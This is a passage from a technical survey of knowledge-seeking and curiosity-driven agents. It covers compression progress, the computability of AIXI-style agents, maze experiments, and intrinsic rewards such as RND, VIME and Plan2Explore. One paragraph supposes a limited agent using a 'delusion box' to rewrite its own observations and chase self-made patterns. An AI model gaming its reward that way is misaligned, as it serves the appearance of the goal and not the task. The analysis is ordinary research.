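They therefore tested the prediction on small programs with ordinary running times, using three systems that are capable of universal computation:

- A 2-tag system repeatedly deletes the first two letters of a word and adds letters at the end that depend on the first one deleted. They ran about 120 million of these, all starting from "aaa".
- Rule 110 is another elementary cellular automaton. They ran it from about 34 million starting rows on a ring of 512 cells, and took the first row that repeated as the output.
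- Brainfuck is a minimal programming language with eight instructions. They left out the one for input and ran about 2.3 billion programs of up to 11 instructions.

Each run could last up to 100,000 steps. For outputs that several programs produced at different speeds, the experiments tracked how the shortest description shrank as the time limit rose, and weighted the outputs by each prior. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last progress, the less progress remained on average. The universal prior again predicted more progress than the length prior. The speed prior predicted more progress than it does in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

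The agreement across three such different systems is encouraging, but the programs are tiny. No Brainfuck description could shrink by more than ten instructions, so the experiments provide little evidence about long series of discoveries. They also did not involve a learning system. A neural network finds its descriptions by training rather than by trying every program in order, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a good learner stays near the theoretical curve.

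They also doubt that recency is all that matters in the real world. Weather and living things seem to have regularities at many scales, and a long record of discoveries about them should count as evidence that more will follow. It is an open question whether a prior with this property can be written down.

### Complex but predictable behaviour

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, apply complexity to the agent's own behaviour. Their agent is a finite machine inside a larger computation, such as a pattern in Conway's Game of Life. Its behaviour is the sequence of its observations and actions, and its interactivity over the next T steps is

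K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

An agent scores highly if its future is complex but follows from its past. The score is the complexity of the future minus its complexity given the past. Suppose the future contains 1,000 bits. If they are all zeros, both terms are small, so the score is small too. If they are fresh coin flips, both terms are about 1,000 bits and cancel out.

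But an agent could record 1,000 coin flips and then repeat them as its actions. The future would have a complexity of about 1,000 bits on its own and almost none given the past, so the agent would score nearly 1,000 bits for replaying noise. Its memory would limit how much it could replay. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity in general, and that the best score rises with capacity.

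The working version replaces complexity with prediction error. It uses two copies of the agent's predictor, one frozen at the present moment and one that keeps learning over the next few steps. The score is the frozen copy's squared error minus the learning copy's. Unlike in the formal definition, the frozen copy has already learned from the past, so a replay that it can predict scores zero. The score measures what the predictor is about to gain by learning, which is close to Schmidhuber's reward for improvement, and it drops to zero if the predictor stops learning.

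In the experiment, the agent had no environment and saw only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. Linear networks sustained their interactivity by producing slowly changing waves, and deeper ones did better. Nonlinear networks soon collapsed into actions with no predictable pattern, though Lewandowski and colleagues caution that unstable training may partly explain this difference. They used networks of at most four layers and looked ten steps ahead.

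They distinguish interactivity from curiosity based on information gain, because the goal of interactivity is not an accurate model of the world. They also suggest that interactivity could serve as an intrinsic reward and encourage exploration much as curiosity does. An experiment without a world to explore cannot test that suggestion.

### Would any of these suit a knowledge seeker?

Rewarding the agent for sophistication would stop it from seeking noise, but would also make it indifferent to most of what it could learn. KL-KSA, the version of the agent that values information gain, can gain up to about 300 bits from a machine with a 300-bit program. If that program halts in any realistic time, its output has only a few dozen bits of sophistication. Using logical depth instead would have the opposite fault, because the agent would be rewarded for watching a computation it has no hope of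 understanding.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber's forecast would work better as a guide to planning than as a utility. An agent that already values compression progress could use it to decide when to move on. The ideal knowledge seeker has no use for it, because it never finds a shorter code for old data. A limited agent that follows the forecast could give up too early. In the long computation, there is nothing to find for 10^18 steps, and the agent would leave long before then.

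Epiplexity is the most promising of these measures, because it excludes noise and accounts for what the agent can compute. But it rewards having a large model, which is not the same as understanding the world. In the experiment with rule 54, epiplexity fell when the network had enough computing power to use the simple rule. An agent whose utility was the size of its best model would lose utility then, so it would have a reason to avoid a discovery that Schmidhuber's agent would be rewarded for making.

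An agent with limited computing power that values epiplexity could also fool itself by using the delusion box to rewrite its observations. KL-KSA has nothing to learn from running a known program in the box, but only because its computing power is unlimited. A limited agent could program the box to run rule 54 from random starting rows and spend its life studying the patterns. It would make real discoveries about cellular automata but learn nothing about the world outside the box.

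## How much of the ideal agent can be computed?

The ideal knowledge seeker cannot run on a real computer for three reasons. To calculate ξ(h), the probability of its history, it would have to determine which programs eventually reproduce that history, and no program can decide this in general. It would also have to add up the weights of infinitely many environments. Even if it could compute ξ, planning would still be hard because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead.

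An infinite sum over environments doesn't make the agent incomputable if the weights and predictions are computable. If the i-th environment on a list has weight 2^(−i), all the environments after the first 20 together have less than a millionth of the total weight. The agent has to consider more environments only when its history has ruled out most of those it has considered. Planning to a finite horizon is then also computable, but it soon takes too long as the horizon grows. Only the universal prior makes the agent incomputable in principle. *From AGI to ASI* also treats the universal prior as the main obstacle to computing AIXI.

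### What a machine can approach

Logicians sort incomputable quantities into levels called the arithmetical hierarchy, with computable functions at the bottom. A program can print the value of a computable function and stop. For some other functions, including ξ(h), a program can only approach the value from one side. A machine can run all programs in parallel and add a program's weight whenever that program has reproduced the history, so its estimate of ξ(h) never falls and its estimate of the surprisal, −log ξ(h), never rises. A machine that approximates the ideal agent this way starts by overestimating a history's complexity, because it hasn't yet found many of the programs that reproduce it.

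Next are the limit-computable functions, for which a program can produce estimates that move up and down and converge to the answer, but nobody can tell how close they are at any given time. The agent's predictions are limit-computable because they are ratios of two estimates that both keep rising. Suppose the machine has found programs with a total weight of 0.02 that fit the history, and programs with half of that weight predict light, so its estimate for light is 1/2. If it then finds programs with another 0.02 of weight that fit the history but predict darkness, the estimate falls to 1/4. Later finds may raise it again.

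If a model is not limit computable, an ordinary machine cannot even approach the answer without an oracle that tells it whether any given program halts. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter therefore require any ideal model to be at least limit computable.

They prove that two knowledge seekers with a finite horizon, Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA, meet this requirement if a near-optimal policy is good enough. For exactly optimal policies, they can only place both agents one level higher, and they expect that nobody can improve on this bound.

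The difference arises when two actions have exactly the same value. The machine's estimates of their values converge, but which estimate is higher may keep changing forever, so the machine may never settle on an action. An agent that tolerates a small loss can keep its current choice until another action's estimated value is higher by a fixed margin, so its choice eventually stops changing.

Whether the predictions are limit computable also depends on how programs that stop producing output are treated. Rescaling the predictions to add up to 1 keeps them limit computable, but leaving those programs out altogether does not, at least on some universal machines, because that requires knowing which programs print forever.

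Limit computability is still a weak guarantee for an agent that has to act, because its estimates for a step may settle only long after that step has passed.

Lattimore and Hutter prove in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that no computable reward seeker is asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment. Any such agent fails in an environment that runs the agent's program to predict its next action and gives a reward of 1 only for a different action. The agent never receives a reward there, although a policy that always chose a different action from the agent's would receive 1 at every step.

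### Exploring in bursts

BayesExp, Lattimore's combination of AIXI and KL-KSA, explores for one effective horizon whenever the information it could gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. If the threshold fell too fast, the agent would spend too much of its time exploring.

A rough count shows how fast the threshold can shrink. Suppose there are I bits to learn in total, the threshold is ε, and a burst lasts H steps. Each burst should yield more than ε bits, so there can be about I/ε bursts, which take I · H/ε steps in total. The share of the first t steps spent on bursts tends to zero if H/(tε) does. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of 1/√t, a burst at step one million lasts 688 steps and the ratio H/(tε) is 0.69. By step ten billion, the ratio is 0.011.

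Leike and Hutter do not expect BayesExp itself to be limit computable, because it uses exactly optimal policies. They replace its information-seeking policy with one whose value is within half the threshold of the best value, and its reward-seeking policy with one whose value is within 2^(−t) of the best at step t. If H/(tε) tends to zero, the resulting agent is limit computable and still weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable stochastic environment. The hostile environment described above cannot defeat this agent, because no program can compute the agent's actions in time.

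### What each replacement gives up

An agent that runs on a real computer needs a smaller set of candidates. Even tiny worlds can be too numerous to list. If every tile of a 6 by 6 maze is either a wall or empty, there are 2^36 possible mazes, or about 70 billion. In the experiments in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter used two models of a maze with a hidden reward dispenser. In one, the location model, the agent knows the whole maze except for the dispenser's position. A 10 by 10 maze then gives 100 candidates, and the agent updates the weight of each one after every observation.

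In the tile model, the agent has separate beliefs about each tile, which may be a wall, an empty space or a dispenser that gives rewards at an unknown rate. This model covers far more mazes, and the computation needed for an update does not grow with the size of the maze. However, when the agent finds a dispenser on one tile, it learns nothing about the others.

With a finite list, the true world is no longer guaranteed to be among the candidates. Complexity can also drop out of the agent's goal. If 100 candidates are equally likely, identifying any one of them yields log 100, or 6.6 bits, however long its program is. Shannon-KSA then still tries to find out which world it is in, but −log ξ(h) no longer reflects how complex that world is.

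Joel Veness and colleagues kept a richer set of candidates in MC-AIXI-CTW (2011), the best-known approximation of AIXI. It replaces Solomonoff induction with context-tree weighting, a data-compression method that mixes models, each of which predicts the next bit from a limited number of recent ones. A model might look only at the last bit if that was a 1, but at the last three if it was a 0. There are 458,330 models that look back at most five bits. The method computes the weighted sum over all of them exactly, giving simpler models more weight, but updates only six nodes of a shared tree for each new bit.

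Context-tree weighting misses every regularity that does not show in the last few bits. It predicts the digits of π no better than coin flips, so a Shannon-KSA that used it would watch them forever. Aslanides decided against using it in *AIXIjs* because it would have learned his mazes too slowly for a demonstration.

Both projects plan with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of examining all of them. In the mazes, an agent has 5 actions and could in principle receive 48 different combinations of observation and reward, so six steps allow up to 240^6, or about 2 × 10^14, futures. The search samples 600 of them. In each sample, it picks actions that have done well in earlier samples, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and draws the observations from the agent's model. Beyond the part of the tree it has already built, it picks actions at random until the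 horizon. The agent then takes whichever first action had the best average result.

This reduces foresight as well as precision. The agents in the mazes plan only six steps ahead, although their discount of 0.99 implies an effective horizon of 459 steps. BayesExp is also limited to six steps, although its guarantee depends on exploring for a full effective horizon. The search also restarts after most observations, because the same history never occurs twice and stored values would be useless.

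For knowledge seekers, the search also needs the range of the utility, so that it can weigh an action's average result against its bonus. Square-KSA's utility is the negative of the predicted probability, so it lies between −1 and 0. For KL-KSA, Aslanides assumes a range from zero to the entropy of the prior, although in his version the utility can be negative when an observation rules out a favoured world. Shannon-KSA's utility is surprisal, which has no upper limit, so he set one of 1,000 bits.

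That choice leaves almost no difference between plans. With six steps and a limit of 1,000 bits, an advantage of one bit counts for 1/6,000, or about 0.00017. If the search has tried each of five actions 120 times, each has a bonus of about 0.33, and one more try changes that bonus by about 0.0014. The search therefore spreads its samples almost evenly instead of concentrating on promising plans. Aslanides suspects this explains some of Shannon-KSA's poor choices.

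Theorists can also change how the ideal agent plans. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) study Self-AIXI, a universal agent that learns to predict its own actions. They prove that its performance approaches AIXI's under suitable conditions, and they interpret one term in its formula as a drive for empowerment. Lewandowski and colleagues describe empowerment as control over the environment, measured by the information that an agent's actions carry about future states. Seeking empowerment differs from seeking knowledge, because an agent in a room with eight lamps and eight switches has 8 bits of empowerment even when it knows what every switch does and has nothing left to learn. Self-AIXI is no more computable than AIXI because it keeps the universal prior.

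The minimum description length (MDL) agent doesn't use a mixture. It picks the simplest environment consistent with its history and acts as if that environment were certain until an observation contradicts it. In mazes where the dispenser always gave a reward, it collected clearly more reward than AIξ, a version of AIXI with a finite list of candidate environments, here all equally likely. The candidates' programs differed only in the dispenser's coordinates, so Aslanides and colleagues ranked them by position, counting places near the start as simpler. The MDL agent searched in that order, while AIξ went deep into the maze and left nearby tiles unchecked. The MDL agent's success depends on the dispenser being near the start.

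The basic MDL agent failed when the dispenser gave a reward only some of the time, because a visit without a reward never refutes the hypothesis that a tile is a dispenser. A later version also accounts for how improbable the history is under each candidate environment. Neither version suits a knowledge seeker, because an agent that is certain of one environment expects to gain no information from any action, so KL-KSA would have no reason to prefer one plan to another.

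The remaining replacement is to limit running time. If the agent considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps, it can run them all. Hutter's AIXItl, a bounded version of AIXI, works within such limits and needs time of the order of t · 2^l for each action. For programs of 300 bits, 2^l is about 2 × 10^90, so the agent is computable but still impractical to run. It also misses any law that takes more than t steps to compute. If its candidates include a fair coin, it will attribute the output of such a law to chance.

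### Knowledge seekers in a maze

In the standard *AIXIjs* experiment, the agent starts in a corner of a 10 by 10 maze and sees only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. One tile contains a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with 75% probability at each step. Other steps give a reward of −1, and bumping into a wall gives −10. The knowledge seekers ignore the value of these rewards but still learn from them, because a dispenser looks like an empty tile until it gives its reward. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports averages over 50 runs.

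With the location model, the agent learns everything it can from the first reward. After that, the only uncertainty is whether the dispenser will give a reward next time, which yields 0.81 bits of surprisal at every step. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA therefore stayed at the dispenser. KL-KSA had nothing left to learn, so it wandered at random and explored slightly more of the maze.

The two noise seekers stayed at the dispenser, so they also collected its rewards. In *AIXIjs*, they collected much more reward than AIξ, the only one of the three agents designed to maximise it. Aslanides says he has no good explanation for AIξ's poor result.

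With the tile model, all three knowledge seekers explored more, and KL-KSA explored far more than the other two. The dispenser was now only one of many things to learn about. In one run, KL-KSA found the dispenser early, moved on, and discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440. In another, it had visited every reachable tile by step 200 and was still refining its estimates of each tile's reward. Its lead was widest next to the noise tile, where the other two did not explore at all.

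The choice of model also affected AIξ, which explored more with the tile model, although it practically stopped after about 150 steps with either. The thesis says AIξ earned less reward with the tile model, because it kept looking for better dispensers after finding the only one, but the later paper says it performed significantly better. Because of this conflict, the experiments are better evidence about how the agents explore than about how much reward they earn.

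They also show that an asymptotic guarantee is a poor guide to performance in a short run. Thompson sampling, which acts on one randomly drawn candidate at a time, has such a guarantee and AIξ does not. Yet Thompson sampling did worse in the maze, and in the thesis none of its 50 runs found the dispenser in the first 50 steps. When it draws a candidate whose dispenser is more than six steps away, the dispenser is beyond its planning horizon. Thompson sampling did better when both agents had a horizon of ten steps and 100 milliseconds per action, because planning with one candidate takes less computation than planning with the whole mixture.

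### An agent that is easily distracted

BayesExp commits to each burst of exploration, so its expected reward drops each time, however rarely it explores. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces Inq, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which avoids this by deciding at every step whether to explore.

Inq considers "expeditions" of every length. An expedition of m steps is the plan with the highest expected information gain over those steps. It may begin now, or Inq may consider it already under way, having begun up to m − 1 steps ago. For each expedition, Inq takes the next action in the plan with probability

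min( 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · expected information gain ),

where η is a constant. Otherwise it takes the action that maximises expected reward. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. For each length m, up to m expeditions can be under way, so together they get at most 1/(m(m + 1)). This is 1/2 for one-step expeditions, 1/6 for two-step ones, 1/12 for three-step ones and so on, which adds up to 1.

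Inq must choose an m-step expedition m times in a row to complete it. For two steps the chance is at most 1 in 144, and for six steps it is about 1 in 256 trillion, unless other expeditions or the pursuit of reward happen to require the same actions. This is extremely slow, but the theorem only requires that Inq never stop trying while there is something to learn. Random choice makes that possible, because an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores infinitely often, even as exploration becomes rarer.

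Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable stochastic environment. The prior gives each environment ν a weight proportional to 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)), with ε > 0, so the prior has finite entropy. The argument resembles the one for KL-KSA. If the expected information gain from expeditions of some length kept reaching a fixed number of bits, Inq would keep a fixed chance of completing them, and its total expected gain would be infinite. This is impossible when the prior has finite entropy. So Inq learns to predict the results of all plans within its horizon and can choose the best one.

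The proof requires that the agent not become more and more farsighted. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent without this restriction can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

Inq is incomputable, but the theorem holds for any list of candidates that includes the true environment, and the agent can run if that list is finite. Cohen and colleagues tested a version with a finite list in AIXIjs, again with 600 samples, six-step plans and 50 runs. In 10-by-10 mazes, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed about equally well. In 20-by-20 mazes, Inq and BayesExp performed equally well and Thompson sampling did worse, probably because it more often drew candidates whose dispenser was beyond the reach of its six-step plans. The other two always had a reason to visit the nearest unexplored tiles.

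Cohen and colleagues note that exploring a maze well just means visiting new places, which an agent could do by counting its visits to each place. They designed Inq for worlds that never return to the same state, such as a conversation, where counting visits is useless, and the mazes do not test it in such a world.

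## What do working reinforcement-learning systems reward in its place?

The knowledge seekers in the mazes kept a list of candidate worlds and updated each one's weight. An agent that learns from camera images or joint angles has far too many candidates to list. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a simulated walking robot whose observations and actions together consist of 26 numbers. A table with only ten intervals for each number would need 10^26 entries.

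Working systems instead use a neural network, whose adjustable weights, θ, store what it has learned about the world. They also replace the ideal utility with an intrinsic reward that the network can supply at every step with little computation. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then learns which actions lead to this reward.

### Prediction error

The simplest intrinsic reward is the error of the network's latest prediction. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines this reward as the surprisal of the next observation, which Shannon-KSA also values. If the network treats its errors as Gaussian with a fixed spread, the surprisal is a constant plus a multiple of the squared error, so the paper uses the squared error as the reward.

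Predicting every pixel of an image is hard and often pointless. An agent that watches leaves in a breeze can never predict where each leaf will be, so its error stays high. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, therefore predict a shorter list of features, φ. One network looks at two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took in between, and φ is what it extracts from each observation to make the guess. A second network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. The reward is

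r = (η/2) · ‖predicted φ(next observation) − actual φ(next observation)‖²,

where η sets the scale. The leaves say nothing about the agent's action, so training does not push φ to represent them.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in VizDoom, a 3D game in which the agent was rewarded only for finding a vest in a map of nine rooms. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, the standard algorithm A3C never learned to reach it, while A3C with the curiosity reward reached it every time. From 350 steps away, the curious agent scored perfectly in 66% of runs, and a version that predicted pixels instead of features never succeeded. They then covered 40% of the image with white noise. The agent that predicted features still learned the shorter task, but the pixel version, which had learned it without noise, struggled.

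The agent had no control over this noise. If it instead has a remote control that switches a television to a random channel, the picture does reveal the action, because a new picture means that the agent pressed the button. φ must therefore distinguish the pictures, and the second network cannot predict which one will come next. With 30 equally likely channels, each press has a surprisal of 4.9 bits, however often the agent has pressed before.

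*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this weakness, which Burda and colleagues had demonstrated in their large-scale study. They added a television to a 3D maze and let the agent control it. Agents then learned to reach the goal much more slowly, although some still managed it in very long runs.

The same study also ran curious agents on 48 Atari games without giving them the score or telling them when a game had ended. Agents with Pathak's features scored higher than random play in 75% of the games. In Breakout, for example, losing returns the agent to a wall of bricks it has seen many times, so it has to stay alive to see anything new. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next. If so, the scores reflect the design of the games as much as the agents' curiosity.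 In some games, the curious agents did worse than random play.

### Error against a fixed random network

A different way to deal with the noisy television is to change what the agent predicts. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use a target network f with random weights that never change. It turns each observation x into a list of numbers. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce that list from the same observation, and the reward is

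r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

A coin flip is unpredictable, but f always gives the same output for the same picture of the landed coin, so f̂ can learn that output. The error should be high for observations unlike those f̂ has trained on, and fall as f̂ trains on similar ones. The reward thus approximates novelty, much as a count of earlier visits would if the same image often came back.

Novelty differs from both surprisal and information about the environment. The predictor f̂ learns to match the outputs of a random network, so it learns nothing about the effects of the agent's actions. The agent is rewarded for pulling a lever with an unknown effect only if doing so leads to unfamiliar images.

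Burda and colleagues compared three agents on six Atari games with rare rewards. All three used PPO, another standard algorithm. One had no intrinsic reward, one was rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation, and one got its intrinsic reward from the random network.

| Game | No intrinsic reward | Prediction error | Random network | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
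| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent rewarded for prediction error ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The experiment sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near the boundary between the rooms the agent could not predict which side it would be on next. Its prediction error there never went away, so the boundary had the same effect as a noisy television, although nobody had put one in the game.

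The random-network agent explored much more, and one long run visited all 24 rooms of the first level. But once it had collected the rewards it knew how to get, it often kept jumping over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangers stay novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent rarely experiences them. The agent also seldom learned to save its keys. The level has six doors but only four keys, so an agent that spends its keys on the first doors it finds cannot open the last two. Burda and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is beyond their method.

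The reward also depends on f̂ not learning too well. A perfect learner would recover f itself, and the reward for every unseen image would be zero, but Burda and colleagues found that ordinary training does not generalise that far. According to *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), which proposes a successor, the original reward has no clear interpretation, and how fast it shrinks with repeated visits depends on the details of training. In *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (2020), Kim, Sano and colleagues object to novelty rewards in general, because a source of noise keeps producing situations new to the agent, even if it can learn nothing from them.

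### Information gain in the weights

VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration) is closer to KL-KSA, which values information gain. Its network has a mean and a spread for each weight instead of a single value. Together these form a belief q(θ), and the reward for an observation is the divergence of the updated belief from the old one:

r = η · KL(q_new ‖ q_old).

The possible settings of the network's weights replace the environments on KL-KSA's list. Once the network has learned that a source is noisy, further noise hardly changes its beliefs, so the reward is small.

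Houthooft and colleagues also derive a link to Schmidhuber's compression progress. A belief q can serve as a compressor, with a code length for the history of

KL(q ‖ prior) + the average over q of −log p(history | θ).

The first term is the code length of the weights, and the second is the code length of the data given the weights. Compression progress is the total code length under the old belief minus the total under the new one, both computed for the history that includes the latest observation. If the new belief is exactly what Bayes' rule gives, the progress equals KL(q_old ‖ q_new), which is the information gain with the two beliefs swapped.

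Compression progress and information gain differ for the coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. If the agent starts undecided and the first toss lands heads, it then gives the 90% hypothesis a probability of 90% and the other 10%. Describing this new belief takes 0.531 bits, and describing the toss with it takes another 0.469, for a total of 1 bit. The old belief takes no bits to describe, but describing the toss with it takes 1.737. Compression progress is therefore 0.737 bits, while information gain is 0.531.

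This is consistent with the earlier result that an ideal Bayesian makes no compression progress. The ideal Bayesian's code for this toss is 1 bit long both before and after it updates. The old compressor in VIME's formula is a belief that has not taken the toss into account, and the 0.737 bits are the extra bits needed if that belief stays in use.

For small changes in belief, the two divergences are almost equal, and Houthooft and colleagues noticed no significant difference between them in their experiments. For large changes, they can differ greatly. If an observation rules out a hypothesis, the reversed divergence is infinite, because the old belief gave that hypothesis some probability. VIME never gives a hypothesis zero probability, so its experiments cannot show which of the two theories describes curiosity better.

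In one of these experiments, a simulated cheetah received a reward only after running five units forward. On this and two similar tasks, agents that merely added random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal. Agents rewarded for squared prediction error also did badly, while those using VIME reached the goal in most cases. Pathak and colleagues report that on the shorter VizDoom task, TRPO scored 26% alone and 46% with VIME, compared with 100% for A3C with the feature-based reward. TRPO is the algorithm that Houthooft and colleagues mostly used. The comparison is loose because the underlying algorithms differ and the VIME figures come from another research group.

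VIME can fail because it uses a crude approximation of the uncertainty about its neural network's weights. It treats each weight as independent, although the right value for one depends on the others. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) used a better approximation and left the rest of the learning algorithm unchanged. Exploration improved considerably on all three tasks tested, so at least some of VIME's limits came from the approximation and not from rewarding information.

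### Disagreement among models

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, present an agent called Plan2Explore, which represents its uncertainty with five separate networks. These start from different random weights and see the data in different orders. Each predicts features of the next image, and the reward is the variance of their predictions:

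r = 1/(K − 1) · Σ ‖μ_k − μ̄‖²,

where K is the number of networks, μ_k is the prediction of network k, and μ̄ is the average prediction.

The justification for Plan2Explore's reward starts from the same split that led to KL-KSA, in which expected information gain is expected surprisal minus expected noise. Plan2Explore assumes that noise is the same everywhere, so the agent only has to look for places where its total uncertainty is high. Sekar and colleagues measure that uncertainty by how much the predictions of five networks differ. In front of a noisy television, all five networks eventually predict the same average grey. Each prediction is wrong, but the predictions no longer differ, so the reward disappears.

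If some sources are noisier than others, the agent can choose badly. Suppose the predictions for one source have a variance of 1 and its noise also has a variance of 1, while for another source the figures are 4 and 100. If both the noise and the beliefs are Gaussian, the expected information gain from one observation is ½ log₂(1 + prediction variance/noise variance). This is 0.5 bits for the first source and 0.03 bits for the second, but Plan2Explore rewards the second more because its predictions vary more. That reward also falls more slowly, since averaging out more noise takes more observations.

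Kim and colleagues question whether the networks will ever agree. If several models fit a complicated source about equally well, the networks may settle on different ones and keep disagreeing, so the noisy-television problem returns.

Plan2Explore trains its exploration policy on futures that its model predicts, so it can head for places where the networks are likely to disagree, instead of detecting novelty only after it arrives. This extends the planning of Sun and colleagues from small worlds with countable states to images.

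The main test used 20 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot walk. Each agent explored for 3.5 million steps without any task reward. A second agent then received the reward function and learned the task inside the explorer's model, with no further practice in the simulator. The average scores were 564 for Plan2Explore, 489 for a version rewarded for prediction error and 342 for random exploration. Dreamer, which received the task rewards throughout, scored 695.

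Plan2Explore's lead over prediction error comes entirely from the eight tasks on which Sekar and colleagues ran all their comparison methods. Plan2Explore averaged 637 on those tasks and prediction error averaged 442, but almost half of that gap comes from one task, swinging up a pendulum. On the other twelve tasks, Plan2Explore averaged 515 and prediction error 521. Planning made a larger difference, as a version that could look only one step beyond what it had already seen scored 227 on the first eight tasks. None of the tasks contained a noisy television, so the experiment does not test the main theoretical reason for preferring disagreement to prediction error.

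### Learning progress

The first remedy anyone proposed for the noisy television was to reward a fall in the error, as Schmidhuber did in 1991 and Oudeyer and his colleagues did later. In the version by Kim and colleagues, the reward is

r = loss(θ_old) − loss(θ_new),

where both models predict the same recent observations. Earlier systems of this kind had to store every intermediate copy of the network between the old one and the new one, which Kim and colleagues consider impractical for more than about three copies. Their old model is instead a running average of past weights. After each update, it keeps 99.95% of its previous value and takes 0.05% from the new model, so half of its content comes from the last 1,400 updates or so.

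Ideally, the agent would reduce its error on everything it could learn about the world, but it cannot measure that error. The formula therefore uses past progress on recent observations as a substitute for future progress on all observations. If the old model used for comparison is too recent, the agent gives up on anything that is slow to learn. If it is too old, the agent keeps collecting rewards for things it learned long ago.

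The formula leaves out the length of the model and the rest of the history, which compression progress includes. A network that forgets one thing while learning about another can therefore return to the first and earn the reward again. Under Schmidhuber's full formula, forgetting would count as a loss.

Kim and colleagues placed their agent at the centre of a virtual room, where it could only turn to look at one of four corners. One corner held a motionless ball, one a ball that moved regularly back and forth, and one a ball that moved at random. In the fourth, balls behaved in more lifelike ways, such as chasing each other or playing peekaboo with the agent. The experiment covered eight kinds of lifelike behaviour and compared the progress reward with several others, including the random-network and disagreement rewards. The progress-driven agent learned faster than the agents using other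 rewards on seven behaviours and ended with the best model on six.

This tests the theory more directly than a game score does, because it measures how good the agent's model became in a room with an unlearnable source. But the agent did not have to learn to see, because the experimenters gave it the positions of the balls in view and told it which ones influenced each other. The reported error ranges also cover only the best five of ten runs.

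### Reading a code length off a training curve

Training a network also gives an estimate of how far it can compress its data. The estimate is the sum of the network's losses on each new example, measured before the network trains on that example. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the example, this sum is the length of an actual code for the data.

A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first example using the network's predictions. The receiver decodes it, and both then train on it in exactly the same way, so their networks remain identical. They repeat this for every example, so the receiver gets the whole dataset without being sent the trained weights. This method is called prequential coding, from "predictive" and "sequential".

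Suppose the loss over 1,000 examples falls from 10 bits per example to 2 and averages 3. The code is then 3,000 bits long, plus a short program that sets up the network and its training. The final network would have encoded the same examples in about 2,000 bits. The difference of 1,000 bits is an estimate of how much the network learned. Finzi and colleagues use this difference in the cruder of their two estimates of epiplexity.

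An agent rewarded for prediction error tries to maximise the sum of its network's losses on each observation, measured before the network trains on it. For an ideal Bayesian predictor with log loss, this sum is exactly −log ξ(h), where ξ(h) is the probability the predictor assigns to the history h. The network's sum is therefore the practical counterpart of the complexity that Shannon-KSA maximises.

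But the total does not measure how much an agent has learned from going back over old data, because further training does not change the number of bits used to encode an example when the agent first saw it. The code for the same data gets shorter only if the learning procedure improves, for instance because the network starts from better weights. If that lowers the average loss from 3 bits to 2.6, it saves 400 bits, minus the bits needed to describe the better starting weights. The agent has to retrain on its whole history to measure this saving.

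### Why few systems reward compression progress

The most obvious obstacle to rewarding learning progress is the computation needed to measure it. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no feasible way to do so. A year later, Burda and colleagues chose not to use measures of improvement because these tend to require a lot of computation and are hard to scale, and their experiments processed almost two billion frames of video games. Kim's running average measures progress with little computation, but only by testing the models on recent data.

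Herrmann and Schmidhuber add that an object's interestingness changes as the model learns, so estimates of how rewarding it is go out of date. Designers also rescale the rewards to keep them from fading away. VIME divides each information gain by a typical recent one, and the random-network agent divides its rewards by a measure of how much they have recently varied. An agent that has almost finished learning its world can therefore still earn rewards of ordinary size from small remaining uncertainties. The guarantees for knowledge-seeking agents, by contrast, rely on the value of exploring falling towards zero as less remains to be learned.

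It is also difficult to know which data caused an improvement. Networks train on batches of examples, and a fall in the loss does not show which example was responsible. Measuring one example's contribution directly would require training the network again without it. VIME keeps up to 100,000 recent observations for most of its tasks, so measuring them all this way could take 100,000 training runs.

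VIME avoids this by calculating how far each observation alone would move the current beliefs. But it updates those beliefs only now and then. If the agent sees the same new event 50 times between two updates, it receives the full reward each time, although the later sightings would have taught it much less.

### Language models and self-chosen goals

A language model's usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to a text, so when the loss falls, the model can encode the text in fewer bits. This makes language models a natural place to apply Schmidhuber's theory, although the loss doesn't count the length of the model itself.

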